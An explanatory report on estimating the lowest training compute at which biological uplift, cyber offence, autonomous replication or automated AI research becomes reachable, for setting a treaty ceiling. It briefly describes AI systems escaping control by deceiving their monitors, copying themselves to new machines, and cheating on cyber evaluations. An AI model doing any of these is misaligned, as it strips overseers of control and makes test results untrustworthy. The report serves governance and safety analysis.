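# Estimating the training compute at which the first dangerous AI capability appears

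## Why one training ceiling faces several thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments already use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and some researchers want an international agreement that would set a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a model. That single ceiling would have to guard against several dangerous abilities. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems, spread itself across the internet or take over the work of AI research. Each ability probably becomes reachable at a different amount of compute, and nobody knows any of these amounts. Since a ceiling fails if it lets even one of these abilities through, the people who set it need an estimate of the lowest amount.

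Politicians and the public actively debated limits on AI development in 2026. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if needed (Fortune, 2026).

### What a ceiling counts

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A FLOP figure is a total, unlike a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in the same time, a developer would need about 5,300 of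 these chips running at their rated speed.

Amounts of training compute vary so widely that only ratios between them mean much. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold every year from 2010. Researchers therefore compare amounts on a logarithmic scale, where each order of magnitude, a factor of ten, covers the same distance. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 operations is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second adds ten times as many operations. The midpoint between 10^24 and 10^25 on this scale is about 3 × 10^24.

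Experts disagree about which operations to count in the total. Developers start with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning then usually took around 1% as much compute. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Leaving out post-training may be tolerable in a rule that decides when a regulator takes a closer look, but in a ban it would let developers make a model much more capable without exceeding the limit.

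The main reason to limit training compute, rather than dangerous capabilities directly, is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Inspectors can check the estimate against the chips in use. Capabilities can be observed only once the model exists, and by then a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

Compute is still a rough proxy for capability, and it is becoming less reliable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission with the same short title as Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers learned to get more out of models by letting them compute for longer while answering and by training them on data generated by other models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*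 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

One alternative to compute is pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Compute has an advantage in an agreement between states that do not trust each other, because an outsider can at least count chips.

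### An example agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's main target is artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare it in advance, hand over the code and data for inspection, and obtain approval. Monitors can pause the run if worrying capabilities appear. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

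A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, including any further training of models that predate the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of the models' developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a treaty could not recall them and could only stop people from training them much further.

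MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the team's numbers and acknowledges how little supports them. It says that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need" to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a system with any other notable dangerous capability. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and loss, predict a model's loss but not what that loss means for, say, its skill at virology. They also hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving quickly.

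The team's ceiling is a little more than half an order of magnitude below the training compute of two models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The team did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, so a ceiling below them looked cautious. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

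The comparison is useful mainly as evidence about superintelligence. The fact that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP cannot destroy humanity is weaker evidence about whether it can walk a novice through part of a weapons project, and the team notes that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out substantial help of that kind. The comparison also goes out of date. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what had previously taken 9 × 10^24, which is more than was used to train either of the two models. The team suspects the true rate is faster. Its draft therefore restricts research into algorithms as well as training, and the team openly calls its ceiling a gamble that 10^24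 FLOP will not be enough.

A ban also relies more heavily on the compute threshold than existing law does. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to trigger notification, testing and other duties. This approach is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. They think regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer examination, but generally shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. If such a trigger is badly placed, regulators can still examine a model on other grounds. The draft treaty provides a second safeguard by monitoring training below the ceiling, but if the ceiling is too high, it allows runs that should never start.

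### Four capabilities

Biological uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm with a biological agent, beyond what other available tools such as textbooks and search engines provide. The concern is less about experts than about people who have the intent but lack the skill.

Cyber offence means finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them to enter, disable or steal from computer systems. A model can do this for a human attacker or on its own.

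Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. If a system did this, shutting down the original would not stop the copies.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do enough AI research and development to speed up AI progress substantially. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of this process. The danger is indirect, because faster research yields better algorithms, which let smaller training runs produce other dangerous capabilities.

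The *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for regulation, names nearly the same four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development, which it treats as something that could accelerate or amplify the other three (Anthropic, 2026). The third item is loss of control rather than autonomous replication. Autonomous replication is an ability, which a tester can look for by giving a model the task and watching how far it gets. Loss of control is an outcome that also depends on how the model is inclined to behave and how well its developer guards it. A model might be able to copy itself but never do so, or it might escape control without copying itself, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it while it runs on their own servers.

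The case for using replication is that only an ability can straightforwardly have a minimum amount of training compute. But this choice leaves some routes to loss of control out of the estimate. Adding a fifth capability to the list can only lower the lowest threshold or leave it unchanged, so any error from the omission makes the estimate too high.

### Putting numbers on ignorance

The onset compute of a capability is the least training compute with which anyone can reach it, at a stated date and with stated methods. The definition includes the date and methods because the figure falls as methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now. Improvement can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary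 compute by a factor of about seven.

Nobody knows the onset compute, but some values are more believable than others. For automated AI research, 10^15 FLOP is absurd, because a single A100 chip running at its rated speed performs that much computation in about three seconds. A probability distribution records such judgements by spreading 100% of belief over the possible values. To use invented figures for a single capability, an analyst might put a 10% chance on an onset compute below 10^25 FLOP, 40% on the range from 10^25 to 10^26, another 40% on 10^26 to 10^27, and the last 10% on anything higher.

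The 10th percentile of this distribution is 10^25 FLOP, meaning there is a 10% chance that the true threshold is lower. The 50th percentile, or median, is 10^26 FLOP, so the true threshold is equally likely to be above or below it. The low percentiles matter most for a cautious ceiling, because they describe the risk that the capability needs less compute than expected.

With several capabilities, it also matters whether their onset computes are correlated, meaning that learning one would change the estimate of the other. Suppose experts learned that cyber offence needs far less compute than they had thought. If they would then also lower their estimate for automated AI research, which draws on some of the same programming skill, the two onset computes are positively correlated. The two are independent if the news would not change that estimate.

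### The lower of two dice

The first crossing is the lowest of the onset computes, the point at which the first dangerous capability comes within reach. The minimum of several uncertain numbers has a different probability distribution from any one of them, as a pair of dice can illustrate.

If you roll two dice and keep the lower number, you get a 6 in only one of the 36 equally likely rolls, because both dice must show 6. You get a 1 if either die shows 1, which happens in 11 of the 36 rolls.

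| Result | One die (rolls out of 36) | Lower of two dice (rolls out of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

A single die roll averages 3.5. If you roll two dice and keep the lower number, the average drops to about 2.5, though neither die has changed. The result is now high only if both dice roll high.

Each die can stand for a capability, and each face for the level of compute at which it appears. If a ceiling permits training up to level 2, each capability has a one-in-three chance of being reachable, but the chance that at least one of the two is reachable is 20 in 36, or more than half. With four dice, the average of the lowest number drops to about 1.8, and at least one die shows a 1 in slightly more than half of all rolls. Four assessors could therefore each correctly report a one-in-six chance that their own capability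 appears at the lowest level, even though it is slightly more likely than not that at least one of the four appears there.

The onset computes of different capabilities may have different ranges, unlike rolls of identical dice. If one die were numbered 1 to 6 and the other 11 to 16, the first would always give the lower number, and the second could be ignored. The minimum onset compute falls well below the separate estimates only when the ranges overlap, so that no one can be sure in advance which capability will appear first.

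Positive correlation also weakens the effect. If two ordinary dice always showed the same number, the lower of the two would average 3.5, just as a single die does. When onset computes have a partial positive correlation, their minimum still tends to average less than each of them does, but the gap is smaller than it would be if they were independent.

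## Defining the four thresholds so they can be compared

The training compute at which cyber offence appears has a definite value only if we define cyber offence precisely. Small models have long been able to explain common programming errors, which gives an attacker a little help. A model probably needs far more training to break into a well-defended bank without human guidance. The first step is therefore to define each capability as an event that has either happened or not, such as a model completing a particular attack under particular conditions.

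### What a definition has to settle

The most obvious choice in defining a threshold is the level of ability. For cyber offence, the definition has to specify the kind of target, how much of the attack the model must carry out itself, and how often it must succeed, which is easy to forget. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the definition requires only that the model "can" do something, testers who make more attempts will find a lower threshold.

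Whether a capability is dangerous depends as much on the user as on the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. The other covers a well-resourced team that is developing a new kind and would use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. The two thresholds could have very different onset computes.

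Uplift has to be measured against a baseline. Google uses a fixed one, a world without generative AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. If the baseline were instead whatever tools people have at the time, each strong model released to the public would reduce the uplift measured for the next one. A threshold that models had already crossed could then appear uncrossed, even though attackers were better equipped than ever.

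Models also do better with tools and with more run-time computing, which is the computing they use while working on a task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Run-time computing can therefore partly replace training, and a larger budget lowers the onset compute, so a definition must specify the budget to give a single onset compute.

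All four thresholds also need to be defined for the same date and the same state of algorithms. Otherwise one capability could seem to come first only because its estimate was based on newer methods.

The last choice is whether the thresholds should account for safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds by what a model could do without safeguards. A training ceiling should follow the same rule, because a developer who wants a dangerous model can leave the safeguards out, and a thief who takes the weights can try to remove them.

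### Why a minimum is so sensitive to loose wording

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful definitions put the onset compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP for biological uplift, 10^26 for cyber offence, 3 × 10^26 for autonomous replication and 10^27 for automated AI research. The first crossing is then at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If an analyst redefines the cyber threshold as "gives useful help to a human attacker", and this lowers its onset compute to 10^24, the first crossing becomes thirty times lower although no model has changed.

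The opposite mistake, making the cyber definition too strict, would not change the first crossing. Even if the onset compute for cyber rose to 10^28, biology would still cross first at 3 × 10^25. Both mistakes move the cyber figure by two orders of magnitude and would shift an average of the four equally far, but only the loose definition changes the minimum. This is why the most loosely defined threshold tends to become the first crossing. Too strict a definition is dangerous, however, when it applies to the lowest threshold. If the biology definition were too strict, the first crossing would appear to be 10^26, and a ceiling just under that would permit biological uplift.

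Several company thresholds can each be reached by doing one thing *or* another. The onset compute for such a threshold is the lower of the onset computes for the two capabilities.

Adding a capability to the list has a similar effect, since it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Google also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. If an analyst added harmful manipulation to the invented list with an onset compute of 10^27, the first crossing would stay at 3 × 10^25, but with an onset compute of 10^25, the first crossing would fall to 10^25.

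Likewise, adding a capability to the list can raise the chance that at least one is reachable, but can't lower it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one of the four capabilities is reachable below some compute ceiling, and a 10% chance that a fifth, manipulation, is. The chance that at least one of the five is reachable is then between 20% and 30%. It is 20% if manipulation is reachable only when at least one of the others is too, and 30% if it is reachable only when none of the others is.

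A long list is therefore no safer than a short one if it contains mild capabilities. These lower the first crossing to a level that is a poor indicator of danger, and states that want to keep training larger models will have good grounds to reject the list.

### What the companies have written

The three leading US developers have each published thresholds, which are the obvious starting point, but they revise them often. The cyber comparison by Anterola and colleagues, dated 20 July 2026, quotes version 3.0 of both Anthropic's policy and Google's framework, although Google had published version 3.1 in April and Anthropic's version 3.4 had taken effect on 8 July. The paper also quotes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

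OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes. The table paraphrases all three companies' wording.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; or replaces scarce experts for a well-resourced team designing new ones | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones, or completes the process without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
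| Cyber offence | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold; the nearest concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | No threshold; a subject for research | No threshold; the nearest concerns stealth and situational awareness |
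| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: equals a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Accelerates AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; or fully automates any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

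The companies' biology thresholds are fairly similar. All three single out non-experts, though Google defines this group by resources rather than training. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" still leave a lot open to interpretation.

On cyber offence, Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do, while Google defines its threshold by how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach High without triggering Google's threshold, for instance if few attackers could use it. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists no new one among later policy changes.

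Autonomous replication is the hardest of the four thresholds to define from company documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI places it among areas where understanding or test methods are still inadequate. Anthropic's closest threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Whether a system meets that threshold depends partly on how much access people have given it, which is unrelated to training compute. An analyst who wants to estimate the training compute at which replication appears will have to write the definition from scratch.

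The threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because researchers would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

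Anthropic also counts this threshold as met if it *expects* the doubling. On 10 November 2026, it stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, because one is about a company and the other about a model. Only a threshold that applies to a particular model can be placed on the FLOP scale, because a company's rate of progress has no training compute.

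### A common method, and whether it equalises severity

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For cyber and biological misuse, they start from expected harm. For each route an attacker might take, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once with AI and once without, then add up the differences over all the routes. If an attack has several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Five stages that each succeed 80% of the time give a 33% chance overall, so a model that makes one weak stage reliable can greatly increase the overall chance. Finally, they multiply the harm with AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less for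 restricted access. It can be more than 1 for freely downloadable weights.

The cyber version starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The paper uses $1 billion, a figure from Californian law, as its benchmark for unacceptable harm. It calculates that the developer of a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to stay below that benchmark. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of additional harm a year. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, which they describe as illustrative, so the method is more useful than the resulting figures.

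For biology, they apply the same formula but find the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold, so they treat the exercise as a way of identifying what is missing. An analyst estimating the minimum onset compute still has to include biology, because leaving it out would assume that it never comes first, which nobody has shown. It is better to give biology a very wide distribution.

For automated AI research, the paper does not use expected harm as the measure, because there is no single route by which faster research leads to damage. It instead proposes measuring AI progress, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a model breaks that trend. The resulting threshold covers the wording used by all three companies.

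This method does not make the thresholds equal in severity. The biology threshold has no number, and a break in a trend does not measure harm. Even for cyber offence, the paper's lowest proposed threshold is not based on the dollar calculation. A model crosses it when its rate of completing the simulated 32-step attack within 100 million tokens is distinguishable from zero. A single success in any number of attempts satisfies the paper's statistical test (a Clopper–Pearson interval whose lower end lies above zero), so the outcome depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. The paper requires them to fix that number in advance.

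Requiring the four events to be equally harmful may be too strict, because a stolen database is so different from an epidemic. Later steps can weight the capabilities by harm. The definitions only need each event to be bad enough that the parties would forbid the training run for that reason alone. A threshold that fails this test is defined too loosely or does not belong on the list. The following definitions illustrate what might pass.

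| Capability | The event |
|---|---|
| Biological uplift | In a controlled trial with harmless substitutes, science graduates using the model complete the hardest steps towards a known weapon at least twice as often as graduates with only textbooks and a search engine |
| Cyber offence | Given only a goal, the model takes over a defended corporate network in at least 10% of attempts |
| Autonomous replication | Starting with one rented machine and a small sum of money, the model obtains new machines, installs working copies of itself and keeps them running for 30 days without human help |
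| Automated AI research | With the model, a leading developer with a fixed stock of chips would progress twice as fast as it would without AI |

All four thresholds would share the same conditions: no safeguards, the best methods known on a stated date, and a numerical run-time budget. Negotiators could reasonably prefer other figures, but they should settle them before anyone looks at test results, because people may be tempted to adjust a definition once they know which models would cross the threshold.

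### How a test becomes a bound

Once the events are defined, testing a real model can narrow the range of training compute at which they could first occur. A pass narrows this range in a very different way from a failure.

If a model passes, the capability can be reached with that model's training compute, so the onset compute is at most that amount. It may be far lower, because the developer may have used much more compute than necessary. In the invented distribution from the previous section, 10% of belief is below 10^25 FLOP, 40% is between 10^25 and 10^26, and 50% is above 10^26. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP passes, the upper range is ruled out, and the two lower ranges grow in proportion to 20% and 80%. If belief is spread evenly within each range on the logarithmic scale, the median falls from 10^26 to about 2.4 × 10^25.

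This bound depends on how well the test represents real hacking. Anterola and colleagues call the simulated network attack the best available public stand-in for autonomous hacking, but not a direct estimate of success against real companies. If real networks are harder to break into, a pass puts an upper bound on onset compute only for the simulated attack.

A failure is weaker evidence. It shows that one recipe, meaning one combination of data, algorithms and post-training, was not enough with the testers' elicitation, which is their effort to bring out everything the model can do. Another developer might succeed with the same compute, or the same model might pass with better tools or a larger run-time budget. A model can also fail by chance. One that succeeds on a quarter of attempts has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row.

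Suppose instead that the model trained with 10^26 FLOP fails the test. Failure was certain if the true onset compute is higher than that, but if it is lower, assume the model still had a 40% chance of failing, which is another invented figure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the two lower ranges by 0.4, leaves the upper two unchanged, and rescales all four to add up to 100%.

| Onset compute (FLOP) | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
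|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 40% | 80% | 23% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 40% | 0% | 57% |
| Above 10^27 | 10% | 0% | 14% |

*All figures are invented.*

After the failure, there is still a 29% chance that the onset compute is below 10^26. The 10th percentile rises only from 10^25 to about 1.5 × 10^25. An analyst who took the failure as proof that the onset compute is above 10^26 would have put the 10th percentile at 1.3 × 10^26, almost nine times higher.

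The comparison depends heavily on the 40% figure, which should vary between capabilities. Google notes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do, but for AI research it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. By that reasoning, a model's failure on a test of automated AI research is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure on a test of biological uplift would be.

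Failures also become less informative over time, because better algorithms can only lower the minimum compute needed. A failure in 2026 is weak evidence of what the same amount of training will produce in 2028, but an upper bound from a 2026 pass will still hold, provided the event itself stays the same.

Companies sometimes cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. This should shift some probability towards lower onset computes, but it does not set an upper bound. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold, so the onset compute of that capability, as OpenAI defines it, can be no higher than the compute used to train Astra.

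## What tests show about the compute each capability needs

When a model passes a test, its training compute is an upper bound on onset compute. The developers of the strongest models often don't publish enough detail for an analyst to work out how much compute they used, so the most useful evidence tends to come from models slightly behind the best.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Where it can, Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 models, calculates training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token of data. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the calculation includes only those.

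GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. Six times 40 billion times 28.5 trillion is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, uses 49 billion parameters at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), and NVIDIA puts its training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures cover only pre-training.

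If a developer doesn't publish these numbers, Epoch AI may estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from benchmark scores. To use benchmark scores, it plots them against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the scores of the model in question. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which do much of their computing while answering.

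Sometimes the only public clue to a model's training compute is a remark from its developer. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which spans almost an order of magnitude.

The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates, with each model's score on the organisation's index of general capability.

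| Model | Published | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
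| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |

Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same score, although training Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute. If both passed a test of a dangerous capability, Grok 3's result would show only that 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for that capability, while DeepSeek-R1's would show that 4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough.

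Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are useful for these tests mainly because their developers usually publish the size of the model and of its training data, so outsiders can estimate the training compute fairly well. The leading open-weight models of 2025 also took little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that those from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI took between 3.4 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Because nobody can withdraw the weights, testers can return to a model that failed a test and see whether it still fails with better tools or a larger run-time budget.

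### Biological uplift

The illustrative definition of biological uplift requires a model to double people's success in a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) comes closest to such a trial. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without a language model on laboratory tasks that stand in for work with viruses. The novices with a model did about 1.4 times as well, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may have reduced their success or more than doubled it. If we represent this uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the true ratio was two or more.

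The effects are much larger on written tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked non-experts to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for people using a frontier model than for people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

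With an odds ratio of 4.7, the other group's success rate is less than 4.7 times the internet group's, and the exact multiple depends on how often the internet group succeeds. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the other group's rate would be 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% had, the other group's rate would be 76%, which is less than double. A definition that requires a doubling should therefore state the expected success rate without AI.

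AISI also carried out some AI-written plans in a laboratory to check its scoring against real results. In its internal studies, novices with a model completed hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't prove that using the model more helped, because keen participants may have both asked it more questions and worked more carefully.

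A likely reason for the gap between plans and practice is that the user limits what the model can contribute. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them, but did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory trials, some participants were delayed because they lacked the experience to spot the models' wrong answers.

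People with some training may gain more than novices. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those using a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Trials of practical laboratory work have mostly tested novices, so they could miss the group that reaches a dangerous level first.

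Other tests remove the human user almost entirely. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* presents ABC-Bench, a set of three computer-based tasks for AI agents. The non-profit compared the agents with biologists who had doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. Every model it tested beat the median biologist on all three tasks. Models did better on the two tasks with well-documented procedures than on the third, which had no published procedure. All three tasks involved programming, the biologists' weakest area, so the comparison probably overstates the models' advantage.

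SecureBio also tried one of the tasks on a real laboratory robot. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the robot's instructions, while a human assistant supplied photographs and passed on error messages. All three runs worked. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, given its small size, which suggests that quite modest training runs can produce some of the relevant skills.

But the robot test covers a small part of a weapons project, and SecureBio does not conclude that AI has definitely made such weapons easier to develop. These tests give no upper bound on the onset compute for biological uplift as defined, because no model has clearly doubled people's success at the laboratory steps. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives only weak evidence that the onset compute is high, because it used models from mid-2025 and could not rule out a doubling even for those.

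### Cyber offence

Cyber tests are cheaper to run than laboratory trials, and a computer can score them, so there are many more results. AISI uses two kinds. Narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

AISI uses the narrow tasks to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raises the estimated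 yearly growth in the time horizon from less than threefold to almost sixfold.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure its limit. AISI obtained these results with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens per task, and without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

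These trends measure change over time rather than with compute. They combine the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, so an analyst can't use them to predict what a run of 10^25 FLOP will produce. They do show how quickly a model's failure on a test becomes outdated as evidence.

The cyber ranges are closer to the event in the definition, the takeover of a defended corporate network. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and involves the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use for their lowest cyber threshold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second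 range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's first result on "The Last Ones" as 2 of 10, and AISI's later figure is 3 of 10.

Both ranges are easier than a well-run company network. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Models also sometimes pass tests by cheating, which AISI (2026) found in all of its cyber evaluations. A completed run is good evidence only if someone has checked how the model did it.

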